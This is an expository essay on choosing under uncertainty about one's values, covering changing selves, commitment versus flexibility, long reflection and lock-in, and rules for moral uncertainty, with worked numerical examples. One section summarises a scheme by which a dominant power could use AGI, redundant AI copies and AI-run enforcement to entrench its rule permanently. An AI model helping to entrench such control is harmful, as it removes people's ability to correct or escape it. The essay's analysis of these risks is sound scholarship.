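*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) argues that a person should choose the option with the highest expected value, using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves rather than their present values alone. A blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, compares giving weight to other selves to a moral duty, because present decisions affect future selves and past selves may have made sacrifices that deserve some return.

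One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job suits her present values, while police work would frustrate her. But police work would probably also make her value conformity more, and she would then be slightly happier in it than she would have been in conservation. Suppose she now rates conservation at 8 and police work at 3, and would rate police work at 9 once she had become used to it. Suppose also that conservation would leave her values unchanged. If her present self has weight w and her future self has the rest, conservation is worth 8 and police work is worth

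3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

She should join the police only if her present self has less than a sixth of the weight.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem was how to see them as oneself. Paul also doubts that anyone can put the satisfactions of different selves on one scale. This second objection could change Aneri's decision. If the 9 she would give police work equals only 7 on her present scale, she should choose conservation whatever the weights. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but it is still unclear whether any such method works.

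Averaging over selves also doesn't rule out the child's strange choice. If the child's present standard is an even mixture of the two reward functions, the child will still ask the mother unless that standard has more than eight ninths of the weight in the average.

The future self will live with the result of a decision, but its preferences shouldn't get all the weight, because the decision can shape them. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She would now much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and prefer having them to having any other, so she will be glad she did not wait. Her later gladness is a poor reason to conceive now. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes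 in how someone presents a choice. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

### Discovering a value and acquiring one

Suppose the forest's owner is unsure whether A or B is the right objective. The owner can spend a month with foresters and naturalists, at a cost of 1, and is equally likely to end up convinced of A or of B.

If the month would reveal which objective was right all along, going is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Felling the forest now is worth only 1, so the owner should go. But if the month would give the owner one of the objectives at random, the later choice would be no better informed than a coin toss. By the owner's present values, going is then worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the owner should fell the forest now. The trustee was wrong to refuse the diary on the basis of this same calculation, but it is correct here because the month provides no evidence.

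The costs, the probabilities and the owner's later behaviour are identical in the two cases. The unriggable condition doesn't distinguish them either, because the owner's expected final objective is the same with or without the month.

To distinguish them, the owner can ask whether the same conviction would have appeared if the other objective had been right. If the naturalists win over nine in ten visitors whatever the visitors' true objectives, being won over is no evidence for B. Similarly, if becoming a vampire makes anyone love being a vampire, the vampires' praise is little evidence that the change is good by your present values.

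This test is harder to apply when there may be no right answer until the person has had the experience. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would accept a machine gently persuading this person to try strawberries, but not a machine forcing heroin on someone who would later ask for more. The post argues that a machine can't distinguish these cases unless its rules for interpreting preferences already include human judgements about the difference. Someone who thinks experience creates some of their values has to decide how much weight to give the new ones, as Pettigrew proposes. If the month would instil an objective at random, the owner should go only if their present self has less than two thirds of the weight.

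An owner who gives merely acquired values no weight may still be unsure which kind of change to expect. If the chance that the month would reveal the right objective is m, going is worth

4m − 0.5(1 − m) = 4.5m − 0.5

This is more than the 1 from felling the forest now if m is above one third.

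## When should an agent bind its own future choices?

Suppose the forest's owner has to spend the month with the foresters and naturalists, but can first sign a contract to fell the forest afterwards. If the month would give the owner one of the two objectives at random, the owner should sign, because by the owner's present values felling is worth 1 and the later choice would be worth only 0.5. If the month would reveal the right objective, the later choice would be worth 5, so the owner would lose 4 by signing. The contract is a commitment, a present act that removes or penalises some of the agent's later choices. Whether a commitment is wise depends on whether the agent will later know more about the right objective or merely have a different one.

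### What a preference for longer menus reveals

Economic theory often describes a planner who ranks complete plans for the future and picks one. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, Koopmans (1962) considered people who instead choose what to do now and which opportunities to keep for later, because their preferences may change.

Kreps turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose a diner can rank every menu that a restaurant could make from a fixed list of dishes, and her ranking meets two conditions. Adding dishes never makes a menu worse. And if adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference once the menu has gained other dishes. Kreps proved that her ranking then fits the formula

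V(menu) = Σₛ max U(dish, s)

Here s is a mood she might be in at dinner, and U(dish, s) is the value of a dish in that mood, weighted by her credence in the mood. The "max" is over the dishes on the menu. Paying extra for a second dish is a sensitive decision, because a diner certain of her averaged taste would have no reason to do it.

The formula does not reveal which tastes she expects to have. For example, if she cares only about how many dishes are on a menu and prefers more, at least two accounts of her future tastes fit her preferences.

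| | Account 1: value in moods 1, 2 and 3 | Account 2: value in moods 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Fish | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 on the first account, and 3, 5 and 6 on the other.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers salad or a coin toss between steak and fish, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between salad and steak. On account 1, the addition is worthless to the diner in every mood. On account 2, she would pay something to have it, because she would choose it in mood 2, when she likes steak best and fish least. The paper proved that choices among such menus identify a single set of possible future tastes, provided that each future taste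 follows expected utility and the diner doesn't care whether she can also randomise between the items herself.

Choices between menus still don't show separately how likely a person thinks a taste is and how strong it would be. A diner who sees a 10% chance of being in a mood where steak would add 9 units of value will pay as much to have it on the menu as one who sees a 90% chance of a mood where it would add 1. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, proposes separating the two by observing how a person's choice of menu changes with the information they have.

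Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse, but people sometimes pay to have fewer options. Someone trying to eat less sugar may prefer a menu with only salad to one that also has cake, because she expects to give in to the cake or to find it unpleasant to resist. Dekel and colleagues therefore dropped Kreps's assumption. They also mention that someone may prefer a short menu because commitment can bring a strategic advantage over other people, or because a long menu takes more effort to think through.

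### A saver who fears temptation

A person may want flexibility and commitment at the same time. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, modelled a saver who expects to learn something about her needs but also expects to be tempted to overspend. She divides her money between spending now, c, and savings, k. Before she learns how much she needs, she judges the result by

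θU(c) + W(k)

where θ is her need for money now. When the time comes to spend, she judges it by

θU(c) + βW(k)

where β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation. Nobody else can observe θ, so she cannot sign a contract that allows more spending only when her need is real. If she felt no temptation, she should keep all her choices. If she already knew her need, she should remove all of them.

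Suppose she has £600, U and W are both logarithms, β is 0.5, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The last column of the table shows how much extra money would make her earlier self as well off with no rule as with one.

| Rule | Spending if need is low | Spending if need is high | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | £300 | £450 | £0 |
| Spend exactly £300 | £300 | £300 | £13 |
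| Save at least £240 | £300 | £360 | £21 |
| Spend up to £250, or exactly £360 | £250 | £360 | £30 |
| Ideal result | £200 | £360 | £34 |

Someone certain that θ would be 1, the average, would fix spending at £300. This rule is better for the uncertain saver than no rule, but requiring a minimum amount of savings is better still because it lets her adjust her spending to her need.

The minimum also costs her nothing if she has overestimated her temptation. Without temptation, she would spend £200 or £360, and the rule allows both. Fixing her spending at £300 would cost her about £20.

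Amador and colleagues prove that if need has an upper limit, the best commitment always includes a minimum of this kind. A tempted saver with need θ wants to spend as much as an untempted saver with need θ/β. In the example, a saver with a need of 1.5 spends as if her need were 3. Her need is never that high, so she loses nothing by ruling out that much spending. When need can take any value within a range, the best minimum lets her spend at most what would be right for the average need among the cases where the minimum binds. With stronger temptation, the best minimum is higher and binds more often.

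A minimum alone is not always the best rule. The saver in the table does better if she also bans spending between £250 and £360. When her need is low, she would like to spend £300, but the ban makes her choose between £250 and £360, and she prefers £250. If her need could also be intermediate, the ban would sometimes push her spending up to £360 instead of down to £250.

Whether such gaps help therefore depends on how common each level of need is. Amador and colleagues found the exact condition for a minimum alone to be best, which is that

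F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises towards the level of need at which the rule starts to bind. F(θ) is the probability that need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. In other words, higher levels of need must not become rare too quickly. If β is 0.5, the density can fall by about 3% for each 1% rise in need. If β is 0.9, it can fall by about 11%, so a minimum alone is more likely to be enough when temptation is mild.

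The best rule is simpler when β is high or low. With the two levels of need in the table, if β is above about 0.58, the saver can get the ideal result by allowing herself only the two ideal sums. If β is below 1/3, she cannot usefully distinguish between high and low need, so she should fix one sum in advance.

A saver can commit to saving a minimum amount by putting money in an account she cannot touch until later. Amador and colleagues suggest that a similar argument could justify a spending cap for governments that value public spending more than citizens do. Halac and Yared study a government that prefers to spend now and privately observes economic shocks that no constitution can fully list in advance.

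A better rule is possible if the government's reasons for spending can be checked. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* shows that if an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The government can spend any amount up to the cap. If the cap is too tight, it can request an audit and then spend the amount the audit finds to be right.

These results assume that whoever writes the rule knows how strong the temptation is and how likely each level of need is. That is plausible for a household with years of bank statements, but much less so for someone trying to guess how their moral views might go wrong.

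### What a fixed rule costs the trustee

Now suppose the trustee will manage n more forests, with the same payoffs and the same unknown objective as the original. A sawmill offers a signing bonus if the trustee agrees today to fell them all. Felling all n is worth n on average. If the trustee would have learned the true objective before felling any of them, keeping the choice is worth 5n. By signing, the trustee would give up 4n, so the trustee should sign only if the bonus is larger than that, which means above 40 for ten forests.

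A colleague certain of the averaged objective would sign the agreement for any bonus, however small. If the trustee has a chance q of learning in time, the expected loss from signing is 4qn. If the founder's diary will arrive only after six of the ten forests have been felled, the loss is 4 × 4 = 16, because the trustee would have felled those six anyway and the agreement affects only the other four.

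A trustee who can break the agreement loses less. Suppose the sawmill will release the trustee for a penalty of 2 per forest. If B is right, the trustee will pay the penalty to avoid a loss of 8, so the agreement costs 0.5 × 2 = 1 per forest on average instead of 4. Ten forests would then require a bonus of only 10.

A commitment can also earn its cost by preventing a bad choice later. Suppose a successor will take over before the diary arrives, and there is a chance t that this person will do the opposite of what the diary supports. Such a successor would leave the forests standing if A is right and fell them if B is right, which is worth −4 per forest. An honest successor is worth 5. Leaving the choice open is therefore worth

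5(1 − t) − 4t = 5 − 9t

per forest. The trustee should impose the felling rule, which is worth 1, only if t is above 4/9, or about 44%. If a bad successor would merely ignore the diary and toss a coin, t would have to be above 89%. And if a bad successor would fell everything in any case, imposing the felling rule would gain nothing, because it would require exactly what the trustee feared.

A rule that forbids felling before anyone has read the diary may be better. It stops a hasty successor but leaves a careful one free to use what the diary reveals. Like the minimum level of savings, it mainly removes choices that the trustee would never want a successor to make. It should have an end date, though, in case the diary is never found.

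### Keeping a civilisation's options open

A society can bind its future choices through a constitution, a treaty or an irreversible act, and it may be as unsure of its objective as the trustee. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) argues that people may not yet know, or even be able to imagine, what would count as a great success for humanity. If so, preserving and improving humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it has a large option value. In terms of the forests, a civilisation that could last for millions of years faces a very large n, so binding all its later choices to today's best guess could forgo a great deal.

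Bostrom concluded that humanity should prioritize preventing existential catastrophes, which include extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord described two examples: a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that gains power over the whole world and that nobody can ever escape.

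In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from such catastrophes and then begin a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would work out what kind of future to aim for before taking any steps they could not undo. William MacAskill, who wrote *Moral Uncertainty* with Ord and Krister Bykvist, made a similar proposal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

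The condition for waiting to fell a forest applies here too. People may lose little by delaying, since even a thousand years is a small part of a future that might last hundreds of millions of years. But they must also be able to make progress on the question, and the wait itself must be safe.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection might not be safe. Stopping everyone from making irreversible changes for centuries would require a powerful world government, which might suppress useful competition and refuse to give up its power. The reflection could then create the kind of lasting regime it was supposed to prevent.

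MacAskill acknowledged in *What We Owe the Future* that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free debate, to stop anyone from locking in a complete set of values. The rule against felling before reading the diary has the same purpose, so this is less paradoxical than it sounds. The dispute is about whether people could enforce such rules on a whole civilisation without giving someone the power to do much more.

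MacAskill now recommends aiming for an intermediate state instead of a particular final one. *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works, describes this state as a waypoint where the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill warned that today's best guesses may contain errors nobody can yet see, and that locking them in could make those errors permanent.

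Choosing a waypoint still requires some value judgements, since someone has to decide what counts as careful reflection and which moral views to protect. But people with very different final aims could agree on a waypoint, just as the trustee and the sawmill could agree to wait for the diary without agreeing on what they will find in it.

### Survival as an option

The argument for keeping options open also gives some people who doubt the future will be good a reason to want humanity to survive. Extinction can't be reversed, but if humanity survives, people can learn more about whether its future is worth having. If it is not, they can change course or end it.

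Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good long future is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −8. A pessimist gives the good future a credence of only 0.3. If nobody could ever correct a bad future, survival would be worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6

If people were certain to recognise a bad future and stop it before it did any harm, survival would be worth 3. The pessimist should then want humanity to survive, even though they are no more hopeful about which future is coming. An optimist with a credence of 0.5 should want humanity to survive even without any correction, because survival is then worth 1 to them.

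The pessimist's answer depends on how likely people are to act. If u is the chance that people in a bad future would recognise it and stop it in time, survival is worth

3 − 5.6(1 − u)

Survival has a positive value only if u, the chance that people would correct a serious mistake in a bad future, is above about 46%. People may be least able to make corrections in such a future. Suppose the chance of correction is 95% in a good future but only 45% in a bad one. The pessimist would put the overall chance at 60%, yet survival would still have a slightly negative value.

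MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives some reasons to expect this pattern. A dictator does not have to listen to opposing arguments or justify anything to anyone, and so may never reflect much on values. MacAskill also expects people who seek that much power to be more sadistic and psychopathic than average. A world under such a ruler is more likely to be bad and less likely to improve.

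Even free people may fail to use the option well. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that the best futures are a narrow target and that humanity could easily miss it. People might reflect for centuries and still disagree. Or they might agree about what is right and not do it, as many people already accept an argument for giving to charity but keep their money. The option-value argument holds only if future people learn, care about what they have learned and have enough power to act on it.

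The argument also assumes that no other civilisation would replace humanity after extinction, which Forethought disputes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, there might be about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

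This correction also affects pessimists who hoped that extinction would rule out a bad future, since another species might create one. The probabilities are guesses, because we know of no other species that has built an advanced civilisation, but assigning extinction a value of exactly 0 is also a guess.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that preventing existential catastrophe should not be the only priority. Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe works best if almost every future is either very good or nearly worthless. But different groups may divide the universe's resources, so that some resources do a lot of good and others very little. Someone uncertain about values should then consider how to improve a future in which humanity survives, as well as how to prevent catastrophe.

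### How a commitment could become permanent

No ruler has yet been able to bind the future for long, because rulers die, later generations disagree with them, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might remove these limits. They define lock-in as an event after which some feature of the world's long-run future is much less uncertain. A society can therefore be locked in and still change within a narrow range.

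Forethought summarises how a single dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. It puts the police and armed forces under AI systems that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building rivals that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
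4. Whenever there is doubt about whether the working systems have drifted, it restarts an original copy to check them.

The last step has no equivalent in human institutions. American judges argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant but can't ask them. The method depends on people being able to reliably give an AGI a goal, which nobody can yet guarantee. If they gave it a slightly wrong goal, the method would preserve that mistake just as well.

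Other technologies could have a similar effect by letting rulers live indefinitely or letting a society design its successors' preferences. MacAskill notes the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral views improve in the same way, new generations help correct a society's moral mistakes, and a society that designed its successors to agree with it would lose that correction.

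Individuals might bind themselves too. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to become permanently certain that their faith is true. In the terms used for the trustee, the zealot sets their credence in the faith to 1 and prevents any evidence from lowering it. They would forgo the whole value of learning about this question for every later decision.

People can gain lasting control without planning for it from the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of world leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they would still have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, each twice as long as the last, which add up to 10,230 years.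 A temporary commitment can therefore last much longer than its original term if the people who benefit from it can decide when it ends.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement that assumes AGI will lead to very rapid technological change. The case for caution does not depend on this figure. When an agent has many choices still to make, even a small chance of binding them all to a mistaken objective can outweigh a substantial present benefit.

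### When flexibility lets worse values win

If a society leaves its values open, the groups that grow fastest or fight hardest may take over, whether or not their values are the best. One possible existential catastrophe that Forethought lists is an evolutionary process that permanently erodes everything of value. A society worried about this has the same reason to bind its successors as a trustee who distrusts the next trustee.

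Forethought points out that refusing to lock in one's values can look "morally reckless", since it risks a later takeover by fascists. But a fascist could make the same argument about a later takeover by democrats. How strong the argument seems depends heavily on how certain the person making it already is of their own values.

In the forest example, a trustee with a credence of 0.5 in A should impose the felling rule only if the chance of a bad successor, one who does the opposite of what the diary supports, is above 44%. At a credence of 0.95, felling is worth 9.1 per forest, an honest successor is worth 9.5 and a bad one is worth −0.4, so the trustee should impose the rule if the chance of a bad successor is above about 4%. A trustee certain of A would impose it if there were any chance of a bad successor, because nothing the successor might learn could improve the decision.

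A democratic government and a fascist one could each do this calculation with 95% credence in its own values, and each would bind its successors if it saw a one-in-twenty chance of the other taking over. At least one of them would be making a very serious mistake. Each would lose less if it were wrong by committing only to rules that preserve elections and open argument, but a government that is sure of its values has little reason to choose those rules over its own.

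## Does the answer change for an agent that does not maximise expected value?

Each of those governments, like the trustee, multiplies the value of an option under each objective by its credence in that objective, then adds up the results. The averaging result depends on this. An agent that combines its candidate objectives in another way may choose differently from an agent that is certain its objective is their average, even when it has only one choice to make and nothing to learn. It may also have no reason to find out which objective is right.

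### Four rules for one forest

Suppose the trustee's credence in objective A is 0.48. Felling the forest is then worth 0.64 on average, so a colleague certain of the averaged objective would fell it. The trustee might follow any of these rules:

- Maximise expected choiceworthiness, as the trustee has done so far.
- Act as if the most credible theory were certainly right. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, in 2014.
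- Find each act's worst value under any candidate objective, and choose the act whose worst value is highest.
- Minimise the largest possible regret (minimax regret), as Regan and Boutilier's program did.

| Rule | Felling | Leaving | Choice | Most the trustee would pay for the founder's diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | +0.64 | 0 | Fell | 4.16 |
| Most credible theory (B) | −8 | 0 | Leave | 0 |
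| Worst case | −8 | 0 | Leave | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Regret of up to 8 | Regret of up to 10 | Fell | 8 |

The agent's decision rule changes which decisions depend on its uncertainty about its objectives. A trustee who maximises expected choiceworthiness or minimises regret agrees with the colleague about felling but, unlike the colleague, would pay for the diary. A trustee who follows the most credible theory or chooses by the worst case disagrees with the colleague and leaves the trees standing, but would pay nothing for the diary. Under the most credible theory, B, the diary can only confirm that the trees should stay. Under the worst-case rule, leaving the forest already guarantees 0, and the diary cannot guarantee more.

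The averaging result holds because a gain under one objective can offset a loss under another, which the worst-case rule doesn't allow. A worst-case trustee would leave the forest even with 99% credence in A, when felling is worth 9.82 on average. The regret rule ignores credences too, so a trustee following it would fell the forest even with 1% credence in A, when felling is worth −7.82 on average.

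Minimax regret can produce a sensitive decision even when the credences are equal. Suppose a clumsy contractor offers to thin the forest, which would be worth 4 under A and −3 under B. The colleague still prefers felling, because it averages 1 and the contractor's work averages 0.5. But felling could fall short of the best act by 8, while the contractor's work could fall short by at most 6, so the regret-minimising trustee hires the contractor.

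Under that rule, an option the trustee rejects can also affect the choice between the others. Suppose the contractor is unavailable, but the trustee could turn the land into a nature reserve, worth −20 under A and 5 under B. The trustee rejects the reserve because it could fall short by 30. But felling could now fall short by 13 instead of 8, while leaving could still fall short by only 10. The trustee therefore switches from felling to leaving.

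The worst-case rule has a different weakness. It requires the candidate objectives to share a zero point as well as a unit, while expected value and minimax regret require only a shared unit. If every value under B rose by 10, felling would be worth at least 2 and leaving at least 0, so a trustee following the worst-case rule would switch to felling.

MacAskill and colleagues mention the view that the worst-case rule suits someone with no idea what credences to assign. The rule seems better suited to that person than to the trustee, who has credences and would discard evidence by ignoring them.

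### Following the most credible theory

The main attraction of My Favourite Theory is that it needs neither a shared unit nor a shared zero point. Critics' objection that it ignores how much is at stake assumes that stakes can be compared across theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives up the rule because of a different objection that does not assume this.

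Suppose a woman finds two moral theories equally plausible and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe act, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold act, worth 5 on whichever theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

If she follows the most credible theory, she will choose the bold act whatever she reads. But if either theory is right, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will support it. On that theory, her plan is therefore worth

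0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Always choosing the safe act would be worth 4. Her plan is worse on both theories, and she can work this out before she reads anything.

She could avoid the problem by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then have to ignore the moral evidence she had just received, and that sticking to the plan would give the moment of planning a special authority that no moment has. Oddly, what is at stake in the example depends on which theory the argument supports. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated version that avoids this.

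The same objection applies to choosing the act most likely to be right. It also applies to the Borda rule, a voting method that MacAskill and colleagues suggest for theories that only rank options, and to methods that rescale every theory's values to the same range or variance. When there are two acts and two opposed theories, all these methods select the act that the more credible theory supports. Applying them to whole plans instead can avoid the problem, but then the right choice depends on options that are no longer available.

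The objection shows that an agent that expects to learn cannot safely ignore the stakes, so it needs some way to compare them. It doesn't affect a one-off choice with no further evidence to come.

### Putting moral theories on one scale

MacAskill and colleagues show how much can depend on that comparison with the example of Harry, who is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. He would get 0.01 units of benefit from the chicken and 0.001 from the vegetarian meal, and eating chicken does 1 unit of harm to animals. On what they call ordinary morality, a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare, so the chicken is worth 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99 and the vegetarian meal is worth 10.

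Harry also gives some credence to the view that human and animal welfare matter equally. This view could differ from ordinary morality by giving animals 10,000 times as much weight, or humans one ten-thousandth as much.

| | Ordinary morality | Equality, with animals counting for more | Equality, with humans counting for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

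The two versions of equality rank every option in the same way. One is just the other multiplied by 10,000, so Harry would eat the vegetarian meal if he were certain of either. Their effect on an uncertain Harry is very different. If ordinary morality is right, choosing the vegetarian meal loses 89. If animals count for more, it gains 9,910, so the threshold credence in equality is

89 / (89 + 9,910) ≈ 0.9%

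If humans count for less, it gains only 0.991, and the threshold is

89 / (89 + 0.991) ≈ 98.9%

With an even chance that animals matter equally, Harry should therefore eat the vegetarian meal on one scaling and the chicken on the other.

MacAskill and colleagues think both scalings are legitimate and treat them as different theories, so Harry can have some credence in each. If he has 10% credence in equality overall, the vegetarian meal is better as long as at least 0.8 of those 10 percentage points go to the version on which animals count for more. The version with higher stakes will often determine the choice in this way. MacAskill and colleagues find this plausible up to a point, but they worry about fanaticism when the credence in the high-stakes version is very small.

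The numbers are deliberately simple, and Harry's real choice involves other moral questions. Some philosophers had argued that vegetarianism is the safe choice because no moral view forbids it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that on total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of welfare, it may be wrong not to buy meat from animals with good lives, because demand for the meat brings more such animals into existence. A restricted diet may also cost money that could go to charity. They estimate that saving a life costs about $3,200, which is what an extra $1.53 a week adds up to over forty years.

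Until Harry settles on a scale, or on credences in several scales, he has no averaged objective. Nobody can then say what a colleague certain of the average would eat, so nobody can say whether Harry's choice is sensitive. The difficulty is much smaller for the diner and for many business decisions, where one person can compare the possible gains and losses directly.

### Objections to treating moral doubt like factual doubt

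The usual case for maximising expected choiceworthiness is an analogy, which Kaczmarek and Lloyd set out in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. The argument is that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts, and should handle uncertainty about facts by maximising expected value, so under moral uncertainty they should maximise expected value in the form of choiceworthiness. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, adds that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, so anyone who wants a separate one for morality should explain why.

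One reply is that many moral views don't provide the numbers needed to calculate expected value. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid both killing and coveting without saying how much worse one is than the other. MacAskill and colleagues propose other methods for such views, including the Borda rule, but Gustafsson's objection applies to that rule.

Another objection is that a theory can dominate a decision just by assigning it enormous stakes, a problem known as swamping. Makins describes a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial view, on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives is worth 10. The winner has 60% credence in a view that favours family, on which giving to the charity is worth 40 and giving to relatives is worth 60. The expected value is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. The charity would have the higher expected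 value unless credence in the impartial view fell below about 2%.

Makins points out that swamping comes from a feature people like: a small chance of a very bad result can justify a precaution, such as wearing a seatbelt. This objection does not undermine the analogy with facts, since unlikely disasters can dominate factual decisions too. But a driver can find out how bad crashes are, whereas the stakes in Harry's dinner changed 10,000-fold without any change in how either theory ranked the meals.

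Makins proposes replacing the value a theory gives an option with how much the person would want that option if the theory were true, and argues that this solves all these problems. The answers come from one person's desires, which include self-interest as well as moral commitment, so someone who cares little about morality would give every moral theory low stakes. Makins accepts that such a person might deserve moral criticism without being irrational. The proposal helps people act consistently on what they want, but Alice was asking what she owes to strangers, and her desires may be a poor guide to that.

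Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that maximising expected choiceworthiness rules out optional sacrifice. Suppose you can save five strangers from a runaway trolley only by putting your legs in its path. Common-sense morality permits this but doesn't require it, while a more demanding view requires it. Unless saving them and refraining tie in expected choiceworthiness, one of them is the only appropriate choice, however confident you are in common-sense morality.

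Kaczmarek and Lloyd suggest that a reason can have one strength for requiring an act and another for justifying it. In their illustration, the reasons for keeping your legs have a requiring strength of ½ and a justifying strength of 10, and the reasons for the rescue have 5 of each. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. You may keep your legs because 10 is more than 5, and you may carry out the rescue because 5 is more than ½. Their rule for moral uncertainty keeps track of both strengths. They object to measuring reasons with a single number, so their objection would apply even to someone who was certain of common-sense morality.

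### Risk aversion and the value of moral advice

Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad results without looking only at the worst one. One of them, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst value an act could have. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If that function is the square of the chance, a trustee with credence p in A values felling at

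−8 + 18p²

This is above zero only if p is more than 2/3. For a trustee who is risk-averse across objectives in this way, felling is a sensitive decision at any credence between 4/9 and 2/3, even if the trustee cannot learn anything more. At a credence of 1/2, this trustee would pay up to 2.5 for the founder's diary, while a trustee who maximises expected value would pay up to 4.

People also disagree about whether such caution is rational. *The Value of Normative Information* (2021), by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not the computer scientist Stuart Russell), shows that uncertainty about this is a problem for the idea that learning which theory is right is always worthwhile. In its main example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or trade it for a coin toss that gives her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She thinks it equally likely that she should maximise expected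 utility and that she should use the risk-weighted rule with the squared chance. The gamble is worth 48 under expected utility, so she should take it, but 24 under the risk-weighted rule, so she should keep the sticker.

An oracle offers to tell her, free of charge, which theory is right. If she asks, she will gamble if it is expected utility and pass if it is the risk-weighted rule. Her chances are then ¼ of getting 96, ½ of getting 32 and ¼ of getting nothing. On expected utility this is worth 40. On the risk-weighted rule it is worth

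(¾)² × 32 + (¼)² × 64 = 22

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted rule | Expected choiceworthiness | Russell's conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking the oracle has the lowest expected choiceworthiness of Rita's options. Both theories rank asking below gambling, so no other method of combining their overall verdicts can rank it first if the method respects their agreements. Expected utility theory, for example, ranks it lower because there is an even chance that the oracle's answer will lead Rita to turn down a good bet. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only agents who are certain that they will go on maximising expected value.

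Russell proposes using each theory only for the cases where it is right. If expected utility is right, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-weighted rule is right, asking leads her to pass, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask. Russell proves that if a rule always makes it worth learning which theory is right, it must combine conditional values of this kind and give every theory the person takes seriously at least enough influence to break a tie. If the rule also always makes it worth learning part of the answer, such as that one of three theories is wrong, it must add up the theories' values, which rules out risk aversion across theories.

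This remedy conflicts with learning about facts. Rico, who is also unsure between the two theories, can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble whose result depends on two coin tosses and on which theory is right.

| Tosses | Expected utility is right | Risk-weighted rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, then tails | 23 | 0 |
| Tails, then either | 23 | 32 |

The gamble is worth 23 if expected utility is right, the same as passing, and 22 if the risk-weighted rule is right. Passing is as good as the gamble on the first theory and better on the second, so Rico should pass.

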